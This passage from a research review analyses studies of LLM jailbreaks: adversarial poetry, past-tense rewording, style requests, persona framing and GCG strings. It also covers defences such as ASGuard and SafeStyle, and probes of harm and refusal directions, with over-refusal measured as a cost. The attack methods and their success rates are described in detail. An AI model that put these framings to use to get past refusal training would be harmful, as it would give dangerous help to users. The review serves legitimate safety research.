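The average refusal rate for the 80 claims, over all models and prompts, ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. Kanke concludes that framing matters far more than content. The range is narrow partly because DeepSeek and Grok refused almost nothing, which lowered every average. Leaving them out would roughly double the spread between claims, to about 22 points. When the refusal rates for the framings are also averaged over all four models, they range from 0.2% for the coach to 46.3% for the political campaign. This range is still about four times as wide as the range for the claims, so the fairer comparison also supports Kanke's conclusion.

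However, "content" has a narrow meaning here. The claims vary in subject and truth but little in harmfulness, since a red herring about Tokyo is not much less harmful than one about gun control. The benchmark does not compare anything like a mildly improper request with a plainly dangerous one, which is the kind of difference in content that refusal training is supposed to detect.

Within some framings, switching from one fallacy to another changed a model's refusal rate by more than 80 percentage points. Models refused ad hominem requests most often, perhaps because these requests attack a person or because the prompts named a fictional opponent. The type of fallacy is part of the task, so *DeflectBench* shows that framing affects refusal rates more than the topic of the claim does, but not that it affects them more than the task does.

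### Requests in verse

Verse changes the form of a request much more than a tone or an opening phrase does. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English and Italian and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

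The 62% figure has no prose baseline for the same requests. Each model's rate is also based on only 20 answers, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. The researchers therefore ran a second, larger test, in which a language model converted 1,200 prompts from the safety benchmark MLCommons AILuminate into verse. The table gives the attack success rates by provider, in percent.

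| Provider | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| All 25 models | 8.1 | 43.1 |

A rise of 35 points over 1,200 prompts is too large to be chance, and each version got one try. But "universal" is too strong a word, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose (0.6% against 2.3%), and GPT-5 nano's rate rose only from 0.8% to 1.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of how the newest models respond to verse.

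Success rates for verse varied more across models (0.6% to 77.2%) than across the twelve categories of harm (36.5% to 52.8%). The categories also differed less than verse and prose did, so in this test the form of a request had more influence than its subject. However, all the prompts were harmful, so the test again doesn't compare harmful with harmless content.

The hand-written poems worked especially well on some models that resisted the converted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 45% of the poems but only 9.7% of the converted prompts. The gap may reflect the skill of the writing or the choice of requests, since the two sets covered different harms. The researchers had the conversion model imitate some of their own poems, so the larger test covers one style of verse rather than poetry in general.

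### How the answers were judged

Three open models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was final. All three were also among the models under test, and DeepSeek-R1 had produced the conversions. Five people supplied 2,100 labels for 600 of the answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between these labels and the models' labels.

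The definition of an unsafe answer included operational instructions and also "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request, so an agreeable reply with little useful detail could count. The rates may therefore be higher than under the StrongREJECT rubric, where vague answers score lower.

Bisconti and colleagues think that their rates are more likely to be too low. They point out that their judges found 8.1% of answers to the prose prompts unsafe, while MLCommons found 20.1% in its own evaluation. The comparison shows that their judges were relatively strict about answers to prose, but the same judges may still have been lenient or confused about answers that continue a metaphor. The human labels covered answers to both kinds of prompt, so separate agreement figures for prose and verse would help settle this.

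### Verse and hidden words

Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, criticises the poetry study for treating verse as a single thing. A poem can differ from prose in metre, rhyme, line breaks, word order and figures of speech, and the study can't show which of these weakened refusal. Figures of speech complicate this most, because a metaphor may replace the words that would have revealed the harm, in which case verse would work partly by concealing the content.

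Bisconti and colleagues' results for the GPT-5 family fit this explanation. The converted prompts succeeded 6.1% of the time on the full model, 3.7% on the mini version and 1.5% on the nano version. A small model may give a harmless reply because it fails to recover the request from the metaphor. But the pattern is not general, since Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable than the larger Qwen3-Max (69.1% against 55.4%).

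In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on Qwen3-14B and found that verse raised the jailbreak success rate from 10.4% to 46.9%. To test poetic devices separately, they took 30 pairs of poem and prose prompts, removed one device at a time from the poems and added it to the prose. On average, each change switched the answer between safe and unsafe in about 16% of cases. No single device was necessary or sufficient, and the researchers conclude that the effect builds up from several irregularities at once.

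Their test of rhyme shows how hard it is to separate form from content. Removing the rhyme made the model refuse 5 of 30 poems it had answered before. Adding rhyme to prose made it answer 7 of 30 requests it had refused. The researchers traced all seven of these changes to vocabulary, because making the lines rhyme had replaced explicitly harmful words with milder ones. When they put the explicit words back into the poems and took them out of the prose, the safety of the answers changed. Substituting moderately neutral words did not have this effect.

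Verse seems to work partly by hiding the words that refusal training has taught the model to notice. The aim may be the same, but the prompt gives less direct evidence of it. In the famous-name experiments, by contrast, the request stayed identical word for word. It is uncertain how much effect verse has beyond hiding these words. A 16% change for each device is hard to interpret without knowing how often any small rewording would change the answer, and 30 pairs are too few to detect modest differences between devices.

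Verse is also a poor example of a short cue. Besides changing the style, the poems in the follow-up used milder vocabulary and were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. An informative control would be prose with the same length and vocabulary as the poems.

### Attention to verse and prose

Sorokoletova and colleagues also measured attention to the prompt while Qwen3-14B wrote the first 50 tokens of its answer. For each prompt token, they kept only the strongest weight from any of a layer's 40 heads. They divided the answer into three phases, the layers into four groups and the words of the prompt into six kinds, such as figurative, harmful and technical, then averaged the weights for each combination. This reduced each run to 72 numbers.

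Linear probes trained on these numbers distinguished verse from prose almost perfectly. Within either format, they were much worse at predicting whether the answer would be harmful, though still better than chance. The researchers infer that the model recognises the poetic form, so a failure to recognise it can't explain why the attack works.

The first half of this result may have a simpler explanation. The poems were more than three times as long as the prose, and each token of a longer prompt tends to receive less attention, so a probe could do well by detecting length. The second half is also limited, because one of the four layer groups contained 33 of the model's 40 layers. Taking the strongest head also hides cases where two heads push in opposite directions, as Yin and colleagues found in other jailbreaks. The network could contain the signal that determines whether the model refuses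 or complies, even if these averages don't show it.

Attention weights also do not show whether the model represents a poem's request as harmful. Measuring projections onto the harm and refusal directions for matched poems and prose could show whether verse keeps the model from detecting harm or affects a later step, but the attention study did not include this measurement.

### Other languages and literary forms

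Queiroz offers a set of criticisms and a plan for a test but, despite the paper's title, reports no experiment in Portuguese. Bisconti and colleagues used only English and Italian, and Queiroz argues that Portuguese might produce stronger or weaker effects because of its flexible word order and traditions of sung and improvised verse. A test would need to vary the metre systematically, which takes some judgement because the same Portuguese line can count as nine or ten syllables, depending on how a reader joins neighbouring vowels.

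It would also need plain Portuguese prose as a baseline. Queiroz suggests that models may have weaker safeguards in Portuguese because they were trained on fewer safety examples in it. If so, Portuguese poems could succeed more often than English ones even if verse had the same effect in both languages. Suppose prose requests succeeded 8% of the time in English and 20% in Portuguese, and verse requests succeeded 43% and 55% of the time. Verse would add 35 percentage points in each language, and the 12-point difference between the poems would come entirely from the language.

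Queiroz also wrote in 2025 that the verse effect still needed independent replication. The Qwen3-14B result extends the effect to another model, but the same laboratory ran the study with the same benchmark, conversion model and judges. Sorokoletova and colleagues mention another study from the laboratory in which folktales succeeded slightly more often than poems. If that result is confirmed, metre and rhyme are not essential, which fits their finding that no single poetic device decides the outcome.

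## Past tense and requested formats

Putting a request in the past tense or asking for the answer as a list can make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. Either change alters only a few words, whereas turning the request into verse alters most of them. Researchers have looked for the cause of the tense effect in the model's attention heads and the cause of the format effect in its training data.

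### The past-tense gap

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried 20 rewordings of each request and counted the request as answered if any rewording succeeded. They repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4, for five of the eight models they tested.

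| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |

With a second judge, which required specific harmful details, past-tense requests had lower success rates, such as 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude. Making 20 attempts also raises the rates, but a single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o.

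If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, a request would almost never fail 20 times in a row, yet 12% of the requests did. The past tense must therefore work much better on some requests than on others. Success was lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because these requests contain words that reveal the harm in any tense.

Rewording a request in the past tense also turns an instruction to produce something into a question about what other people did. The future-tense versions are a useful control because they are questions too. They succeeded far more often than direct requests on most models, so the question form and the repeated attempts probably explain part of the effect. The past tense seems to explain the rest, which is nearly all of the effect for Claude.

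Rephrasing a request as a question about the past can also change what information would answer it. OpenAI (2025) published examples from tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. When asked about past tactics for promoting racism, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outlined discriminatory laws, segregation and propaganda, much as a history textbook would. When asked how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors, OpenAI's o4-mini described methods that a reader could copy. Both count as failures in the test, but only o4-mini's answer clearly provides what a user making the original request would want.

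In the same tests, the past tense was the most effective jailbreak against the two Claude models, which were otherwise fairly robust. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied. OpenAI made this comparison by reading the answers and found that its automatic grader had made many errors. The tests date from summer 2025, before the release of GPT-5, so they are weak evidence about current models.

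### Adding past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that refusal training includes few harmful requests in the past tense, and that what a model learns from present-tense requests doesn't carry over to them (the training-coverage explanation). To test whether more past-tense examples would help, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

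| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The refusals carried over to new requests, as the explanation predicts. But the model also refused more harmless requests, which shows that it became more cautious in general, so the lower attack success rate doesn't prove that it learned anything specific about tense.

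Missing examples also can't be the whole explanation, because refusal training in English carries over fairly well to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in two languages but need to represent different tenses differently. They did not test this by examining a model's internal representations.

### Finding attention heads linked to tense

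In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the attention heads involved in the past-tense attack in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated the attack and separated the requests that a model refused only in the present tense from those it refused in both.

For each group, they compared a past-tense run with a present-tense run and scored the connections between the model's components. The score for a connection from component u to component v is

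score(u → v) = (u's output in the past-tense run − u's output in the present-tense run) × average gradient at v

The gradient measures how much a small change in v's input changes the model's final output. If u's output differs by 2 between the runs and the average gradient is 0.3, the connection scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the gradient is 0, the connection scores 0 however much u's output differs.

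The researchers kept the highest-scoring connections and selected the heads that appeared only when the past tense led to a harmful answer. This left 11 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 to 10 in each of the other models.

Setting the output of these heads to zero lowered the past-tense success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. In Llama, the rate fell from 42% to 29%. The smallest drop, from 38% to 34% in Gemma-2-9B, could easily be noise with 100 requests. The selected heads therefore seem to contribute to the jailbreak in some models, but most of the successful attacks still worked without them.

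### What rescaling the heads did

ASGuard, the defence that Park and colleagues built from this analysis, first rescales the heads instead of switching them off. It multiplies each number in a head's output H by its own learned factor:

H′ = H ⊙ s

For example, an output of (2, −1, 4) rescaled by factors of (0.5, 1, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0). The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the factors, so that the model would refuse harmful past-tense requests. They then fine-tuned the weights on refusals with the rescaling on, and removed the rescaling afterwards. This is meant to force the model to learn a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the affected heads.

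Each cell below gives results for the original model, the model with rescaling alone, and the model after the full procedure, in that order. Over-refusal is the percentage of difficult harmless requests from OR-Bench that the model refused.

| Model | Past-tense attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 → 13 → 8 | 28.9 → 66.2 → 66.8 | 68.2 → 64.3 → 68.2 |
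| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 → 37 → 8 | 12.9 → 42.6 → 70.5 | 74.2 → 73.1 → 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 → 26 → 19 | 70.5 → 72.4 → 88.0 | 72.2 → 50.3 → 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 → 17 → 9 | 43.5 → 48.8 → 69.2 | 60.5 → 59.5 → 60.6 |

The full procedure greatly reduced attack success in three of the models and preserved general knowledge in all four. But over-refusal more than doubled in Llama and rose more than fivefold in Qwen. Park and colleagues describe ASGuard as minimising over-refusal, which is true only compared with some harsher methods. They also don't mention a separate test set, so the models may have been trained on versions of the same 100 requests used to test them.

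The paper's summary score obscures much of this over-refusal because it averages the drop in attack success with a measure that combines refusal of toxic requests, over-refusal and MMLU. On Qwen, ASGuard scores 58.8 and ordinary fine-tuning with 30% refusals scores 58.7, even though the fine-tuned model refused 98.5% of the difficult harmless requests.

A control with ten random heads in Llama helps show how much the choice of heads matters:

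| Intervention on Llama | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, random heads | 25 | 43.3 |
| Rescaling, selected heads | 13 | 66.2 |
| Full procedure, random heads | 5 | 89.0 |
| Full procedure, selected heads | 8 | 66.8 |

Rescaling random heads achieved more than half of the reduction in attack success that rescaling the selected heads did, and it caused less over-refusal, so much of the effect comes from training any set of heads to produce refusals. The selected heads had a clearer advantage under the full procedure, where they caused far less over-refusal than random heads at a similar attack success rate. Researchers would need to test several random sets to show that this difference is reliable.

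The tense-trained Llama also became more resistant to attacks that don't use tense. Attack success fell from 15% to 1% for GCG strings and from 30% to 15% for requests written as formal logic. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence generalises. Together with the higher over-refusal, it suggests that ASGuard made the model more inclined to refuse overall, rather than only fixing a fault in how it handles the past tense.

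Later tests of ASGuard on other attacks gave uneven results. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own defence on nine attacks. With 120 training examples, ASGuard raised the share of harmful requests refused from 87.5% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1 and from 61.7% to 62.7% on a DeepSeek model. On OpenChat-3.5, the share rose from 43.2% to 97.6%, but over-refusal rose from 4.0% to 35.6%. Obidov and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they were also testing their own defence. They describe ASGuard as fixed rescaling, so they may not have used its fine-tuning stage. They also trained it on other kinds of attack, so their results don't contradict the results for tense.

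### Do the heads detect tense?

Park and colleagues trained linear probes to tell past-tense from present-tense prompts, and based on the results they call one Llama head an internal tense detector. The probe on that head was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the next best and 50% for guessing. Probes on some of the 11 heads did worse than guessing.

These scores are evidence that a few heads carry some information about tense, but they are low for a tense detector. The verb usually makes the tense obvious, so a head that specialised in tense should allow almost perfect classification. The researchers interpret a rise in one head's accuracy after the defence, from 71.88% to 73.44%, as a sharpening of its function. Both figures would fit a test set of 64 prompts, in which case the rise amounts to one more prompt classified correctly.

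The way the researchers selected the heads is another reason for doubt. They compared past and present tense in both groups of requests and discarded heads that appeared in both, which should exclude any head that responds to tense alone. The selected heads distinguish past-tense prompts that led to harmful answers from those that led to refusals. The runs also included the answers themselves, so some of these heads may respond to the text of a harmful answer.

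The probe on the head in Llama's first layer, for example, could not identify tense. Park and colleagues also found this head when they applied the same method to GCG strings, which have nothing to do with tense. They suggest that it has a more general role in refusal.

The selected set therefore probably includes features that accompany a successful past-tense jailbreak, such as treating the request as a historical inquiry or preparing to comply. Park and colleagues report that targeting only the heads most responsive to tense worked less well than targeting the whole set. Their broader explanation is that the model detects the harm but the past tense keeps it from refusing. They did not measure the harm or refusal directions to test this.

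Some behavioural evidence supports their account. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that summaries of the reasoning in OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, mentioned a possible harm, but the models often then answered because the question was historical.

An experiment could separate tense from historical purpose by varying them independently. For example, it could include present-tense questions about historical events and past-tense sentences that introduce requests for current instructions. The heads' activity should vary with the tense of the verb if they respond to grammar, or with the purpose of the request if they respond to historical inquiry.

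### How style words raise attack success

The work on requested formats starts from the wording of standard safety benchmarks. Many of their harmful requests contain style words, such as a request for a list, that are irrelevant to the harmful intent. Xiao and colleagues define ASR inflation as the rise in attack success that these words cause:

ASR inflation = ASR with the style words − ASR with the intent alone

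Suppose a model answers 30 of 200 requests in their original form and 18 after researchers remove the style words. The rates are 15% and 9%, so the inflation is 6 percentage points. This is a net figure. For example, the model might have answered 20 requests only with the style words, 8 only without them, and 10 both ways.

Inflation was positive in 32 of 36 models across seven benchmarks, and it correlated moderately with a model's attention to the style words. Trends were similar with two other judges. Inflation had no significant correlation with a model's size or release date.

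Longer style phrases produced slightly more inflation, but the correlation was 0.129, so length explains less than 2% of the variation between requests. This is some evidence that the content of a short phrase matters more than its length, though none of the phrases resembled a long procedure.

In a more controlled test, Xiao and colleagues added the same six style requests to each of 50 harmful intents. The table shows the average rise in attack success across the 36 models.

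| Requested style | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 |
| News story | 13.4 |
| Poem | 10.2 |
| Legal document | 5.1 |
| Code | 3.5 |
| List | 1.5 |

The list, the paper's main example, had almost no average effect here. Since all six additions turn the intent into an explicit request, this suggests that making the request explicit doesn't explain the larger rises. The styles with larger effects tend to change more than the layout. For instance, a news story about a crime is a different kind of text from instructions for committing it. Asking for a poem is also different from writing the request in verse.

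### Training on a style weakens refusal in that style

Xiao and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate common formats with harmless requests. They call this superficial style alignment, in which a model learns the style of its training examples but not the safety principles behind them. In the public instruction-tuning data for the OLMo models, word pairs from style phrases that had caused inflation were more common than word pairs from phrases that had not. This correlation fits their idea, but common phrases could differ from rare ones in other ways.

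The researchers also tested the idea more directly with a fine-tuning experiment. They took 1,000 harmless instructions and made several versions of each, including one without style words, one that asked for a list and one that asked for a poem. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any that mentioned safety. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version and tested each copy on 2,134 harmful requests in all of the styles.

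Fine-tuning made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, whichever version of the examples it trained on. This fits earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. But the increase was much larger when the harmful requests used the same style as the training examples. Replacing some of the styled examples with plain ones reduced this increase, while moving the style words from the start of the instruction to the end made little difference. The pattern was the same for news stories and legal documents.

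The model seems to respond mostly to the meaning of the style request. To test whether it had simply learned to comply when a prompt began with certain words, Xiao and colleagues reworded the harmful list requests so that they no longer shared the opening of the training examples. Attack success still rose significantly. The rise was much smaller when the requests shared the opening words but did not ask for the same format.

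This is good causal evidence that training on harmless examples in a style can weaken refusal in that style, though training on lists also weakened refusal in other styles. Because the experiment applied extra training to a finished chat model, it doesn't show how the 36 original models came to respond to style words.

### Refusals in the matching style

The defence, SafeStyle, adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data and rewrites them in the same style as the other examples. Xiao and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including adding safety examples in their original wording. For the main test, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 instructions in one style. The table shows by how many percentage points fine-tuning changed the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B for harmful requests in that style.

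| Style | No safety examples | Original safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

SafeStyle prevented the loss of refusal in every style. For lists, the original safety examples worked almost as well. For poems, they left attack success 16.6 points higher than before, so matching the style mattered much more. The other two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-12B, showed the same contrast for poems.

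Another defence, which limited how much fine-tuning could change the first few words of an answer, kept attack success on Llama within about a point of its starting level in five of the six styles. But the model also improved less on ordinary requests in most styles. The defence's success suggests that much of the damage from fine-tuning comes from changing how the model starts its answers, which would fit with how models tend to continue as they began.

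The advantage of matching styles was small on some ordinary data. When Llama was trained on Dolly-15K, a collection of instructions in mixed styles, attack success rose by 41.6 points without safety examples. It fell by 3.7 points with the original safety examples and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. Answers to ordinary instructions were about as good with SafeStyle as with the other defences, but this measure wouldn't detect refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. ASGuard caused many such refusals without lowering MMLU scores.

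### Missing refusals or a learned association

The past-tense work explains the jailbreak by a lack of refusals in a certain form, and the work on formats explains it by an abundance of harmless examples. Both explanations predict that adding refusals in the missing form will help, so the success of the two repairs doesn't favour either one. The difference appears when the number of refusals and the number of harmless examples vary separately:

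| Harmless examples in the style | Refusals in the style | Coverage gap predicts | Learned association predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Weak refusal | Normal refusal |
| Many | None | Weak refusal | Weak refusal |
| None | Some | Normal refusal | Normal refusal |
| Many | Some | Normal refusal | Weaker refusal as harmless examples increase |

For formats, the evidence supports a mixture of the two explanations. In Xiao and colleagues' first fine-tuning experiment, which used only harmless examples, refusal weakened most for requests in the same style as those examples. A coverage gap alone would not explain this, since the model's original refusal examples stayed the same. But in the test of SafeStyle, 50 refusals were enough to offset 10,000 harmless examples. If the model learned only how often a style accompanies a harmless request, a ratio of 200 to 1 should still have favoured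 compliance. The model apparently learns from a few refusals that style doesn't determine whether a request is harmful.

There is less evidence for tense. Neither Andriushchenko and Flammarion nor Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless past-tense questions alone. If such fine-tuning raised attack success much more for the past tense than for the present or future, it would show that the same kind of association can form. This still wouldn't establish that the association caused the original gap between tenses, because a model could also have learned from pretraining that questions about the past are usually innocent.

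OLMo-2-7B would be a good model for a fuller test because it answered 28% of the harmful requests phrased in the past tense and its instruction-tuning data are public. Researchers could count the harmful and harmless past-tense requests in those data, then retrain the model with one kind removed at a time. The association would be the better explanation if removing the harmless requests closed the gap without adding refusals to the data, and coverage would be the better explanation if the gap closed only after researchers added past-tense refusals.

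## Whether different framings use one internal route

Personas, past-tense phrasing and poetry have little in common as text, but they could all defeat refusal at the same point inside the model. If they do, one defence might work against all of them. If each framing uses its own route, a defence built for one might not stop the others.

### What each route predicts

Refusal could fail at any of its three stages. The model may not detect the harm, it may detect the harm but not form a refusal signal (as Park and colleagues proposed for requests in the past tense), or it may form the signal but not express it (as Zhong and Li concluded for a compliant persona). In the table, "normal" means as strong as it is for the plain request, which the model refuses.

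| Route | Harm signal | Refusal signal | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not registered | Weak | Weak | Strengthening the harm signal |
| Harm registered, no refusal formed | Normal | Weak | Strengthening the refusal signal |
| Refusal formed, not expressed | Normal | Normal | Removing whatever blocks it |

A framing can also use several of these routes at once. To tell the routes apart, researchers have to measure harm and refusal separately. The usual refusal direction mixes the two because researchers find it by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers.

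### One vector against many jailbreaks

The main evidence for a shared route comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They combined 352 harmful requests with 26 kinds of jailbreak, including personas, style rules, distracting tasks and GCG strings. For each kind that worked well on a model, they built a jailbreak vector from the middle layer at the end of the instruction:

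v = mean over requests of [h(request with jailbreak) − h(request alone)]

In four older models that are easy to jailbreak, these vectors pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One represented happiness, and the other came from translating requests into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak.

The researchers then subtracted each vector in turn while the model ran on jailbreaks that had succeeded. The table shows the percentage that still succeeded, averaged over vectors from the same and other kinds of jailbreak. For the middle column, the researchers first removed a harm direction from the vectors.

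| Model | Jailbreak vectors | The same, harm direction removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |

In Vicuna 13B, the vector from an evil persona and the vector from GCG strings each stopped every jailbreak in the test. The vectors therefore transfer across persona, style and unreadable-string jailbreaks, at least in the first four models. In the Llama models, few jailbreaks worked even without a vector, and the test covered only two or three kinds, none of them a simple persona.

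Subtracting the vectors also lowered MMLU scores, by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen. Qwen's near-perfect result may therefore be partly due to general damage to the model.

Another reason to interpret the transfer cautiously is that each vector contains some of the difference between refusing and answering, whatever caused it, because the model refused the plain requests and answered many of the jailbroken ones. Subtracting the vector pushes the model back towards refusal. That could work against two jailbreaks that acted in different ways, provided their effects converged by the middle layers. The transfer is therefore good evidence that the effects converge, but weaker evidence that the framings produce them by the same route.

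### Is the shared part a loss of perceived harm?

Ball and colleagues think the shared part is mostly a drop in how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful. They built a harm direction by comparing the harmful requests with harmless versions that kept most of the words. Successful jailbreaks had a lower cosine similarity with this direction than plain requests, though the drop was small in MPT.

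The middle column of the table tests whether this drop matters. Compared with a random vector, removing the harm direction cost the jailbreak vectors about 70% of their advantage in the two Vicuna models, about half in Qwen and only 3% in MPT. A loss of perceived harm could therefore explain much of the transfer in some models and hardly any in another. (The paper prints the same figure, 35.37, for Llama 3 8B and a smaller Llama model, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

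The size of the drop did not predict which jailbreaks worked best. A poem jailbreak had one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen, the evil persona had a fairly small drop but succeeded 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may recognise the harm without refusing, or that following the user's instructions may take priority.

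It is also unclear whether their direction measures harm. They checked it by adding it to harmless questions, which made the model refuse them, but a refusal direction would have the same effect. They took the direction from the end of the instruction, close to the template tokens where Arditi and colleagues found refusal. When they averaged over the whole instruction instead, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT. The drops they attribute to harm could therefore partly reflect refusal.

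### Measuring harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* avoids this problem by measuring at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the answer. The researchers used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and looked at the requests each model got wrong. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests the model had answered resembled other harmful requests. At the template token, they resembled harmless requests the model had answered. Harmless requests the model had refused showed the opposite pattern.

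The template tokens also affect behaviour. Without them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and by 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models.

The researchers turned the first position into a harm score:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful mean) − cos(h, harmless mean)]

A request with cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 at every layer would score 0.2. A negative score means the request looks more like a harmless one. The refusal score is calculated the same way at the template token, using the means for refused and answered requests.

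Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions differ. The researchers then asked the models whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For harmless prompts, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm direction evidently changes the model's judgement of the prompt, while the refusal direction mostly makes refusal-like words more likely.

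The researchers used the separate scores to compare three kinds of attack. Persuasive rewordings sometimes pushed the harm score below zero, as expected under the first route. GCG strings and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal score while the harm score often stayed high, as expected under the second. Of the three, the templates are closest to a persona, but the study did not test personas or literary style separately.

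### Harm features that feed refusal features

Yeo and colleagues found a similar separation with sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They identified the features that mattered for refusal in each of seven categories of harm, then labeled those that appeared in every category as refusal features and the rest as harm features. This labeling is indirect, but suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% from suppressing random features. The harm features therefore seem to help activate the refusal features.

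The researchers then compared each harmful request reworded to look innocent with an explicit version that the model refused. The table shows how much less active the features were in the reworded version.

| Rewording | Gemma, refusal features | Gemma, harm features | Llama, refusal features | Llama, harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Failed | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

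Llama's results look like the second route, since the refusal features weakened a good deal and the harm features hardly did. Gemma's results look like a mixture of the first two routes. Even in Gemma, rewordings that failed to jailbreak the model typically reduced harm-feature activity by 30%, so a somewhat weaker harm signal is not enough on its own to cause a jailbreak. The rewordings combined many tactics, so the averages don't show the separate effect of a persona or a change of style.

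Another of their tests is closer to pure framing, because it left the request unchanged and added a phrase that presented it as fiction or satire. These phrases reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word about fiction produced a large drop, and also suppressing the harm features reduced the activity only a little further. The word may therefore suppress the same refusal features that the harm features activate. Internal measurements of such short cues are rare, but an automated attack produced these phrases, and the words with the largest effects in Llama were harder to make sense of.

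### Predicting success across 35 methods

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence against a shared route in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts. That is 300 more than 35 times 300, so the total may include the plain requests. The methods included personas and style rules, but also many-shot prompts, which contain a long run of examples, and text with letters replaced by numbers.

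The researchers trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed on each of five open models. On new attempts using the same methods, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. They then took the ten most successful methods, left one out of the training data and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for a Mistral model with little safety training, however, transferred consistently better.

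Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt, but part of their result could come from differences in how often the methods worked. On Mistral, the best method succeeded over 90% of the time and the median one 26%. A probe could score well by detecting which method was used and predicting success from that method's success rate, but this would not help with methods missing from its training data.

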